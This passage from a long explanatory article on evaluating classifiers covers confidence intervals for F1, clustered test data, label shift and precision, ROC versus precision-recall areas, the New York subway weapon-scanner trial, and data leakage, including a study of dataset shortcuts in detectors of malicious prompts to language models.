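The other solution is an analytic approximation, which treats a small change in F1 as a weighted sum of small changes in the cells of the confusion matrix. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) derived such formulas for both averages in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*. For the camera's macro F1 of 0.867, their formula gives an interval of 0.84 to 0.89. About 97% of the variance behind that interval comes from 115 images, the 100 that show people and the 15 false alarms, so more images of clear paths would hardly narrow it.

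The approximation needs a reasonable number of cases in every class. In a simulation by Takahashi and colleagues with classes of 80%, 10% and 10%, coverage for macro F1 was 79% with 25 cases, 86% with 50, 91% with 100, and close to 95% with 500 or more.

A simple way to get an interval for the F1 of a single class is to start with J = TP/(TP + FP + FN), which leaves out the true negatives and is 60/115 for people. Given those 115 images, J is a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula gives its interval, and F1 = 2J/(1 + J) converts the two ends. The person F1 of 0.69 has an interval of 0.60 to 0.76.

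A class-wise report contains many such figures, and each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. With three recalls and three precisions, the chance that at least one interval misses can be as high as 30%. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (Yuan and Jiang, 2025) gives a method for joint intervals, which are wider so that all of them contain their true values 95% of the time. A cruder correction divides the 5% error allowance equally among the six intervals, which widens the one for person recall to 0.47–0.72.

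### How many cases make an interval trustworthy?

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks, half classification and half segmentation (outlining a structure such as a tumour). Each group of tasks had 19 trained models. Nobody knows the true performance of a real model, so the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results on each task and treated that as the truth. They drew thousands of artificial test sets from each distribution, computed an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

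Confidence intervals from the ordinary bootstrap needed about 50 cases to reach roughly 94% coverage for accuracy, and about three times as many for balanced accuracy (the macro recall of the previous section). Some combinations of model and task had much worse coverage than the rest. At 50 cases, all of these combinations for accuracy had imbalanced test sets, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. This would be expected if the size of the smallest class limits coverage, because 50 cases may include only two or three from that class.

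Fifty cases were enough for an interval that reflected the uncertainty accurately, but the interval was still wide, so these numbers shouldn't be read as a recommended test size. An interval 0.1 wide typically required about 250 cases in the classification tasks, and one 0.05 wide required about 1,000 for balanced accuracy. At the camera's recall of 0.60, an interval 0.1 wide would require about 365 images of people. Since people make up 1% of the collection, developers who sampled at random would have to label about 36,500 images to get that many.

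### A test with no misses

Suppose the developers improve the camera until it finds every person in the test. How low must its miss rate be? If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below m, the test must be large enough that a classifier with that miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m)

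To show that the miss rate is below 1%, you need 299 cases with no misses. To show that it is below 0.1%, you need 2,995. In general, zero misses in n cases puts the rate below about 3/n, so a perfect score on the camera's 100 people would show only that it misses fewer than about 3% of people.

Here n counts images of people, so at a prevalence of 1% the two tests need about 29,900 and 299,500 images in all. Even a classifier that meets the 1% target can fail. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. Developers can plan for this by allowing one miss in 473 cases, or two in 628, which gives the same confidence. But they have to choose the plan beforehand, because if they start with 299 cases and extend the test whenever a miss turns up, a bad classifier gets several chances to pass.

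### A hundred images of ten people

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, which frames from a video are not. If a classifier misses a man in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss him in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. Several scans of one patient aren't independent either, because they show the same anatomy and often come from the same scanner.

Suppose the test has B images of each person, and write ρ for the correlation between the outcomes (found or missed) of two images of the same person. The sum of one person's B outcomes has B variance terms of p(1 − p), plus B(B − 1) covariance terms of ρp(1 − p). Compared with independent images, the variance therefore grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

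design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Dividing the number of images by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

Now suppose the camera's 100 images show only 10 people, with 10 images each and a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is 100/5.5, or about 18. Using 18 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for recall from 0.50–0.69 to about 0.38–0.79. This interval is still a little too narrow, because ten people are too few to show reliably how much people differ. Anglin reduces the effective sample size further to allow for this, which widens the interval to 0.35–0.81.

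Filming the same ten people for longer would barely help. As B grows, the effective sample size rises toward a limit equal to the number of people divided by ρ, here 10/0.5 = 20. One image each of a hundred different people would give an effective sample size of 100, five times that limit. Anglin gives an example with a weaker correlation of 0.1, a recall of 0.90 and 400 texts to label. The margin of error is ±0.043 with 10 texts per author and ±0.093 with 50.

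In video, the correlation usually fades as frames get further apart. When it decays exponentially, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) approximates k frames as worth k/(2τ) independent ones, where τ is the decay time in frames. At 30 frames per second and a decay time of one second, a one-minute clip has 1,800 frames but is worth only about 30 independent ones. If the clip follows one pedestrian throughout, it is probably worth less, because the pedestrian's dark coat keeps even distant frames correlated.

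Clustering is especially dangerous in a test with no misses, because ρ can't be estimated from the data. If 299 frames without a miss show only 30 people, and each person's frames always succeed or fail together, the test effectively has 30 cases. It then shows that the miss rate is below 9.5%, not below 1%. False alarms can cluster too. For example, all 15 of the camera's false alarms might come from two oddly shaped signposts.

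### What happens when evaluators ignore clustering

Anglin simulated a classifier with a true score of 0.90, tested on about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people. The correlation within a person was only about 0.1, but intervals that ignored it contained the true score about 65% of the time. Adjusting for both the effective sample size and the small number of people brought that back to about 95%.

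*Beyond Point Estimates* simulated larger clusters, with 100 to 300 observations in each of 50 to 200 clusters. When strong correlation stayed constant within a cluster, naive intervals mostly had between 20% and 45% coverage. When it faded with distance, as it might in video, coverage was between 74% and 93%. The paper's own method adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, which accounts for the correlation between errors in the same cluster. Its coverage stayed above 91% in these simulations, but the method depends on having many clusters.

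In the paper's real example, a model used smartphone sensors to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting. Its macro F1 on data from 25 people was 0.774, against an illustrative target of 0.755. Treating all observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001, so the model appeared to beat the target clearly. Allowing for clustering gave a standard error of 0.020 and a p-value of 0.18. The fivefold increase in standard error means the data were about as informative as one twenty-fifth as many independent observations.

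Even researchers who work on intervals can overlook the correlation between examples from the same person. Takahashi and colleagues illustrated their formulas with a classifier of sleep stages, tested on about 59,000 half-minute recordings from 62 people. They reported a macro F1 of 0.805 with an interval of 0.801 to 0.809, calculated as if the recordings were independent. Each person contributed about 950 recordings, so a within-person correlation of just 0.01 would make the interval roughly three times as wide. The runner-up's score of 0.772 would still fall below it. With a correlation of 0.1, the interval would be nearly ten times as wide and would include the runner-up's score.

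The bootstrap can account for clustering if it resamples people instead of images. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) does this by drawing patients with all of their images. This still works poorly with few people. In Anglin's simulation with 30 texts per person, the intervals' coverage was below 90% when there were fewer than 20 people. Adding an invented person with one success and one failure, then resampling people and then texts within each person, worked better.

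### What the interval leaves out

The choice of cluster depends on what the developers want to generalise to. If the camera's ten people all walked down the same street, no formula can estimate from the test how much recall varies between streets, and the interval of 0.38 to 0.79 applies only to other people on that street.

A confidence interval covers only random variation in sampling from one source, not wrong labels, reuse of the test set or changed field conditions. A million more summer images would make the camera's interval very narrow, but recall in winter could still be much lower without contradicting it.

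## What happens to precision when a class is rarer in use than in the test?

Class frequencies can differ between the field and the test set even if the images within each class look the same. Suppose the camera is installed on a quiet road where people appear in 1 frame in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. It still detects 60% of the people, but its precision for people falls from 0.80 to about 0.28.

### Deriving precision from prevalence

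Write π for the prevalence of people, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N frames, πN show a person, and the camera finds rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N frames show no person, and the camera raises a false alarm on f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, which is Bayes' rule applied to a classifier:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

Dividing true alarms by false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

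true alarms per false alarm = (r/f) × π/(1 − π)

For the camera, r/f is 0.60/0.001515, or 396. At a prevalence of 1%, π/(1 − π) is 1/99, so there are 396/99 = 4 true alarms for each false one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are about 0.4 true alarms for each false one.

| Frames | Prevalence of people | False positive rate | Precision for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each class | 33.3% | 0.33% | 0.99 |
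| The camera's test set | 1% | 0.15% | 0.80 |
| People in 1 frame in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.28 |
| People in 1 frame in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.04 |

Of 100,000 frames from the quiet road, 100 show a person, and the camera detects the person in 60 of them. It also raises about 151 false alarms. F1 for people drops from 0.69 to 0.39, while overall accuracy rises slightly, from 0.982 to 0.985.

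The false positive rate is higher in the first row because the camera misclassifies vehicles as people five times as often as it does clear paths (5 in 900 versus 10 in 9,000). The other rows keep the test set's ratio of ten clear paths to each vehicle. If the quiet road had as many vehicles as clear paths, there would be about 333 false alarms per 100,000 frames, and precision would be 0.15. So with more than two classes, projecting precision also requires knowing the mix of the other classes.

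### A projection from 15 mistakes

The figure of 151 false alarms is scaled up from the 15 in the test. If we treat that 15 as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare independent events, its exact 95% interval is 8.4 to 24.7. On the quiet road, that means 85 to 250 false alarms, and a precision of 0.41 down to 0.19. This range assumes that recall is known. If recall also varies across its own interval of 0.50 to 0.69, precision ranges from 0.17 to 0.45. Any clustering among the false alarms would widen the range further.

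A small balanced test would be even worse. With 100 images of each class, the expected number of false "person" alarms is 0.67, and about half of such tests would have none. Those tests would give a precision of 1.00 but almost no information about how many false alarms to expect on a road.

To restore a precision of 0.80 at 1 in 1,000 without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.015%. To show that they had done so, they would have to test the classifier on about 20,000 images without a person and get no false alarms.

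Opitz gives a rule that avoids the 15 false alarms altogether. An operator runs the classifier on unlabelled field data, counts how often it predicts the class, and computes

precision ≈ recall × expected prevalence / share of cases predicted to be in the class

If the camera labels 211 of 100,000 frames "person" and people appear in 1 frame in 1,000, the estimated precision is 0.60 × 0.001/0.00211 = 0.28. This works even if new kinds of signpost on the road trigger extra alarms, because the count includes them. But the operator must know the prevalence, and recall must be the same as in the test. Opitz describes the rule as an idealised approximation that ignores domain shift (changes in what the inputs look like). No similar rule estimates recall in the field from precision on the test, which is one reason to report recall for every class.

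### Estimating the new class frequencies

Operators often don't know the prevalence, and labelling enough frames to measure it is expensive. Under label shift, where only the class frequencies change, they can estimate it from the classifier's predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, so the rise in predictions is evidence of an outbreak.

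The calculation starts with the confusion matrix. Divide each row by its total to get the chance of each answer for each true class. If those chances still hold in the field, then for the camera

share called "person" = 0.0011 × clear path share + 0.0056 × vehicle share + 0.60 × person share

There is a similar equation for each of the other two answers. The left-hand sides come from unlabelled field frames, which leaves three equations with three unknown shares. If clear paths and vehicles stay at ten to one, the solution for people reduces to

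π = (a − f) / (r − f)

where a is the share of frames called "person". On the quiet road, a is 0.211%, and the formula correctly gives 0.1%.

That calculation assumed f was known exactly, but the interval from 15 false alarms runs from 0.085% to 0.25%. The estimated prevalence is 1 in 470 at the low end of that interval and negative at the high end. The operator therefore can't tell from the camera's test whether people are twice as common as 1 in 1,000 or absent, however many unlabelled frames they collect. Lipton and colleagues warn that rare classes can produce negative estimates, which they replace with zero when retraining a classifier.

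The method works much better where people are common. Outside a railway station, where 20% of frames show a person, false alarms have little effect, and the uncertainty in recall puts the estimated share between 17% and 24%.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the truth as data accumulate, given three conditions:

1. Each class looks the same as before. This is the label-shift assumption itself.
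2. The labelled data contain every class that occurs in the field. A camera tested without any cyclists can't estimate how many there are.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that no class's pattern of answers is a mixture of the others' patterns. If the camera treated people exactly like clear paths, no count of its answers could separate the two.

A nearly non-invertible matrix is also a problem, because small errors in it become large errors in the estimate. A rare class makes this worse. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues applies to the camera only with roughly 40 million or more labelled images. Such bounds are very cautious, but they imply that developers who can choose what to label should collect equal numbers of each class. Precision on the test set then no longer predicts precision in the field, but the estimates used to calculate field precision improve.

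A failure of the first condition can go unnoticed. Suppose people still appear in 1 frame in 100, but poor light cuts the camera's recall from 0.60 to 0.06. In 100,000 frames, it finds 60 of 1,000 people and raises about 150 false alarms. The total of 210 alarms is almost the same as on the quiet road, so the correction would wrongly estimate that people had become ten times rarer, when the camera had missed 940 of them. An independent count would expose the error by showing that there were about 1,000 people, of whom a working camera would have found about 600. Lipton and colleagues also suggest reweighting the labelled images to match the estimated class frequencies, then testing whether they resemble the unlabelled ones.

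### Correcting the scores

New class frequencies also change what a classifier's scores mean. If the camera gives an image a 50% probability of showing a person, that figure assumes the prevalence in its training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction. Multiply the probability pᵢ of each class by the ratio of its new prevalence πᵢ′ to its old one πᵢ, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

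corrected pᵢ = (πᵢ′/πᵢ)pᵢ / Σⱼ(πⱼ′/πⱼ)pⱼ

If people made up 1% of the training data and make up 0.1% of frames on the road, the 50% becomes 9%.

When the new prevalences are unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate them from the scores. They start with the training prevalences as their estimates and correct every score using the current estimates. The average corrected score for each class becomes its new estimated prevalence, and they repeat both steps until the estimates settle. This is an instance of the EM algorithm, a general method for fitting models when some information is missing, in this case the labels.

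They compared EM with the confusion matrix method on artificial two-class data, using a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class. When one class made up 10% of the new data, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. Although these estimates were poor, correcting the classifier with EM's raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true prevalences. But an operator who used 18.1% instead of 10% in Opitz's rule would overestimate precision by a factor of 1.8, so an estimate that improves decisions can still be too inaccurate for reporting performance.

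### Why the old threshold stops working

In the earlier example, missing a person carried a penalty of 100 and a false alarm a penalty of 1, so the rule was to answer "person" when the probability exceeds 1/101. That rule is still right on the quiet road if the probabilities are corrected. If they are not, the threshold has to rise from about 1% to about 9%. An operator who leaves it at 1% will stop the machine for frames in which the true probability of a person is about 0.1%. Stopping for such a frame avoids an expected penalty of about 0.1 for missing a person, but adds an expected penalty of about 1 for a false alarm.

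Label shift affects thresholds chosen in other ways differently. A threshold set to find 90% of the people in a class keeps that recall, but produces more false alarms per person found when the class is rarer. A threshold set to reach a precision of 0.80 will fall below 0.80. The threshold that maximises F1 also depends on prevalence, as *CODE-II* (2025), a study of heart recordings, acknowledges about its own thresholds.

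Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how much a change in class frequencies harms performance on 30 medical imaging tasks. They tested a neural network for each task on balanced data, then on data in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Thresholds tuned on the balanced data did not work well on the imbalanced data. F1 differed from its development value by as much as 0.46, even though the researchers had changed only the class frequencies.

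Their remedy is to recalibrate the scores using estimated field prevalences, then choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. This lowered expected cost by 25% on average compared with uncorrected scores, and it still worked when they added small errors to the prevalences. In the camera example, people are a hundred times rarer than the rarest classes in these experiments, so the operators shouldn't assume the method would tolerate such errors as well there. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

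### What ROC and precision-recall curves show

Developers who don't want to choose one threshold can plot the results at all of them. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under either curve summarizes it in one number. The ROC area is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The precision-recall area is an average of precision over different levels of recall, and guessing gives an area equal to the prevalence.

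Under label shift with two classes, the precision-recall curve changes but the ROC curve doesn't. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers on 10,000 cases with 50%, 10% or 1% positives. The area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically with the share of positives, while the area under the ROC curve stayed the same. At one point on the ROC curve, precision fell from 0.87 with 10% positives to 0.39 with 1%.

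*CODE-II* suggests judging the area under the precision-recall curve by its ratio to prevalence, so an area of 0.60 at 5% prevalence counts as 12 times better than random. Richardson and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the effect of prevalence. A perfect classifier would be 20 times better than random at 5% prevalence but only twice as good at 50%.

The ROC curve's stability also makes it easy to misread. The camera's operating point has a false positive rate of 0.15%. Lowering that rate to 0.015% would raise precision on the quiet road from 0.28 to 0.80, but on a plot whose axis runs from 0 to 100%, both points lie almost on the left edge. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area because a small false positive rate can still mean many false alarms.

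*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find early cancer in images of the oesophagus, scored at 100 normal images for each cancerous one. Precision was low for most of the 11 teams. One team had an ROC area of 0.78 in the development phase, but its precision at 90% recall was 0.01, about what it would get by flagging every image. Another team's precision at 90% recall was 0.015 in development and 0.163 on the full dataset, while its ROC area barely changed (0.832 and 0.820). Most of that apparent improvement is probably due to prevalence, because the organisers' evaluation sets have only 7 to 10 normal images per cancerous one before resampling.

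### Is the precision-recall area better for rare classes?

Many researchers would conclude from such examples that results on rare classes should be summarized by the area under the precision-recall curve. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used simulated classifiers to argue for precision-recall plots on imbalanced data. Two of the classifiers had similar ROC areas, but one placed many more positives at the top of its ranking, and only the precision-recall area distinguished them.

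McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric than the area under the ROC curve when classes are imbalanced. They found 424 papers that make this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Their main argument is mathematical. Draw a threshold t at random from the scores of the positive cases, and write FPR(t) for the false positive rate there. Then

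ROC area = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / share of cases scoring above t]

Only a small share of cases score above a high threshold t, so the precision-recall area gives extra weight to false positives with high scores, whereas the ROC area weights all false positives equally.

If a classifier ranks six images from the highest score to the lowest, and only the second and sixth show a person, the ROC area is 0.375 and average precision (the usual way to compute the precision-recall area) is 0.42. Swapping either the top two images or the bottom two raises the ROC area to 0.50. But average precision rises to 0.67 with the top swap and only to 0.45 with the bottom one.

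The choice between the precision-recall area and the ROC area depends on which mistakes matter, not just on how rare the class is. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and only the top candidates will be used, as in picking molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend the ROC area when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a rare heart condition, instead selects models by average precision, because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list. For screening, McDermott and colleagues assume a threshold low enough to catch nearly every case, while the heart study assumes one high enough to limit false alarms.

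McDermott and colleagues also prove that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in another, choosing models by that area mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and under one procedure it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Results were mixed on real datasets, where the groups' prevalences differed less.

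Richardson and colleagues answer Saito and Rehmsmeier with a partial ROC area, which covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 10%. It separates the two simulated classifiers and doesn't change with prevalence. But a 10% limit would be far too loose for the camera, because at that false positive rate, even a camera that found every person on the quiet road would have a precision of 1%. Richardson and colleagues also show that adding many easy negatives to a test raises the ROC area without any improvement in the classifier. Thousands of frames of empty road would raise the camera's ROC area in this way but leave its precision-recall area unchanged.

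The case against the general rule seems sound, but neither area is much use to someone about to install the camera, because both include thresholds that no operator would choose. Recall at the highest tolerable number of false alarms per day and precision calculated for the prevalence on that road are more useful.

### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York City tested weapon scanners made by Evolv in its subway. The police reported 118 false positives in 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, a rate they gave as 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scans found 12 knives and no guns, according to police figures reported by CBS News.

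A commentary published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, puts the "false positive rate" at 90%. The 90% is the 118 false alarms divided by all 130 alarms, which is one minus precision. The police divided the same 118 by all scans and got 4.3%. The actual false positive rate is 118 divided by the number of scans of people without a weapon. It must be close to 4.3%, because few of the people scanned are likely to have carried a weapon.

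If each knife accounts for one correct alarm, precision was 12/130, or 9%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 15%. Precision for guns alone was 0/130. A false positive rate of 4.3% might be tolerable if a third of passengers carried weapons, but the scanners found a knife in only 1 scan in 229. If 1 passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, a scanner with the same false positive rate would raise about 430 false alarms per gun, even if it detected every gun. The same arithmetic applies to weapon detectors in schools.

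The counts aren't enough to calculate recall, because they don't include the weapons that the scanners missed. No alarm sounded in 2,619 scans, and the police figures don't show how many of those passengers were armed. The scanners found every weapon if none of them were, but only half if 12 were. The scanners found no guns, but this doesn't show that no passengers carried one, since scanners unable to detect guns would also have found none. The police also didn't report how many passengers refused a scan, and people carrying weapons had the most reason to refuse. To measure recall, the city would have had to search a random sample of the passengers who set off no alarm, or send testers through with known weapons.

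## When is the held-out test set itself too easy?

The camera may find fewer than 60% of the people on the road, even if people are as common there as in the test, because the test may be easier than the task. Most faults that make a test too easy are forms of leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. This relationship is absent when the classifier is used in the field, so a test score that depends on it is too high.

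### The same people on both sides of the split

Splitting individual images at random makes the test set too easy when the images come in groups. Suppose the camera's developers filmed from a moving car, shuffled the frames and put 70% of them into training. If each person appears in 10 frames, the chance that none of the other nine frames of a person in a given test frame are in training is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. Almost every person in the test set therefore also appears in training, in the same coat and in front of the same wall. This correlation between test and training frames raises the measured recall, whereas correlation among the test frames only reduces the effective sample size.

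Suppose half of the 100 person images have a neighbouring frame in training. The camera finds 45 of those 50 people and 15 of the other 50. The reported recall is still 0.60, but the recall for a new person is 0.30. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help, because neighbouring frames always differ by a few pixels. Developers of language models often can't check for overlap. As an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out, these models train on so much of the web that nobody knows which test material their training data includes.

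In medicine, the groups are patients. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (Rahman and Bagci, 2026) cites two experiments on how the data are split. In one, on retinal scans, improper splitting raised the Matthews correlation coefficient by up to 0.43. In the other, on brain scans, the choice of split changed accuracy by tens of percentage points.

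Their own study covers 5,300 X-rays of single teeth from 3,243 patients at two clinics in Bangladesh. The classes are healthy, caries (decay), crowned and root canal. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. They kept all of a patient's images in the same part. Their best model had a macro F1 of 0.979 and found 94% of the teeth with caries.

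They then trained the same model on data from one clinic and tested it on data from the other. Macro F1 fell by only 0.008 on average. Recall for caries was 0.95 in one direction and 0.88 in the other. The lower figure has an interval of ±0.15 over three training runs, so it may not be a real drop. Both clinics used the same X-ray unit and sensor, so this did not test how the model would do with other equipment.

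Rahman and Bagci didn't run an image-level split for comparison, so nobody knows how much patient leakage would have raised the test scores here. The effect may have been smaller than usual, because more than 60% of the patients with several images have teeth in more than one class, which makes recognising the patient a poor guide to the class.

### Preparing the data before splitting it

Leakage can also come from steps taken before the data is split. To help a classifier learn a rare class, developers often duplicate its examples or generate variations of them. If the camera's developers made ten copies of every person image and only then split the data, nearly every person image in the test set would have an identical copy in the training set. They should split first and copy only within the training set. If they choose input features by how well they predict the answer, they should also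 do that using only the training set. Otherwise, some features will be chosen because they happen to fit the test cases.

Sometimes an input reveals the label. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included the patient's use of blood pressure drugs. The model would have been of little use for a new, undiagnosed patient.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of such errors from 17 scientific fields. The reviews identified 294 affected papers, and every review reported leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems. These figures don't give a general rate of leakage, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. But the true number of affected papers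 is probably higher, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran published predictions of civil war. Four papers had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Three of the results depended on filling in missing values in a way that mixed training and test data, and the fourth depended on inputs that were proxies for the outcome. Readers could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

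### Training on the future

A random split also lets a classifier learn from data newer than the test cases. This is a serious flaw when testing detectors of malicious software (malware), because attackers release many variants of the same program. A classifier that has seen one variant from 2016 will easily recognise others from that year, but a detector installed in 2015 would have seen none of them.

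Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Published F1 scores for Android malware had reached 0.99. The authors retested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, with random cross-validation and then in time order, training on 2014 and testing on the next two years. They also varied the share of malware, which they estimated at about 10% of real apps. In each row of the table, the training and test data contain the same share:

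| Split | Share of malware | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time order | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Time order | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's score of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. It is easy to get a high F1 when malware is that common. If 90% of the apps are malware, a program that calls every app malware has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. With 10% malware, its F1 would be 0.18. Drebin did no better than 0.95 when it was tested in time order.

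Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period come from the same dates. If the malware is older, a classifier can separate the two by looking for Android functions that only newer apps use.
3. The test has a realistic share of malware.

The test conditions changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the best published scores, but it came last of three when the detectors were tested in time order with 10% malware. Drebin and a neural network that used Drebin's inputs both did better, and the neural network had an average monthly F1 of 0.64.

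*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 with random folds to 0.47 with a time-ordered split, and the neural network's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The network lost its lead over Drebin in this longer test, so a fair split doesn't guarantee that a ranking will last.

Not all of these drops are due to leakage. The classifiers in the time-order tests trained on a single year and then ran for up to four years without an update, while those in the random-fold tests trained on apps from every year. A company that retrained its detector regularly would probably see smaller drops, but it would have to test each new version on later apps to find out.

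### Recognising the dataset instead of the class

Developers who need more data often combine several collections. If one collection contains mostly people and another mostly empty roads, a classifier can score well by recognising which collection an image came from. For example, the images of people might come from a supplier whose lens gives a slightly yellow picture. A yellow tint would then predict "person" in training and in any test set drawn at random from the same mixture, but not on the street.

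In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied this problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts to a language model, such as attempts to get around its safety rules. Fomin used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B.

The classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on held-out test sets. Fomin then trained the classifier on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset, after merging two that were nearly the same. The AUC for all these predictions together was 0.912. With three other language models, the AUC also fell, by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

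Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy dataset by dataset:

| Dataset | Held-out test set | Whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

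The enron dataset consists entirely of harmless company emails. When the classifier had trained on some of these emails, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest, compared with 17.4% when it had trained on none. Among the datasets that contain only attacks, recall ranged from 43% to 99% when the whole dataset was held out of training. Recall on the dataset with 99% was 0% when Fomin used a small Qwen model instead of Llama, so the average drop is a poor guide to performance on any particular new source.

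Eleven of the 17 datasets had only one class, which makes the shortcut trivial. Anything that marks a text as an enron email also marks it as harmless. To see whether such marks exist, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The problem also affects datasets with both classes, which make up four of the six in the table and include the one with the largest gap.

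Fomin also looked for shortcuts among the classifier's inputs, using activations broken down into more interpretable features. If a feature reflects real signs of an attack, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is left out of training. For 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights, leaving out one of the datasets cut the weight by at least half or reversed its sign. Yet switching off all 14 changed the area under the ROC curve by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. None of seven standard remedies closed it.

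The gap may have other causes. The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and if their scales differ, the combined area falls even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The accuracies all use a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold varied widely between datasets, so a better threshold would recover some of the loss. But an operator with no labelled data from the new source couldn't choose that threshold and would still have the loss.

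### Missing cases and wrong labels

A test also becomes easier when its makers leave out cases that are hard to label. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study on diagnosing autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The dental study left out blurred images and overlapping teeth. *TESSERACT* counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and dropped the rest, about 13% of the source collection. An operator has to deal with those apps too, so even the F1 of 0.58 may be too high.

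Suppose the camera's developers threw out 40 further images of people who were far away or half hidden, because the labellers couldn't agree about them. If the camera would have detected 10 of those 40 people, its recall on all 140 would be 70/140, or 0.50.

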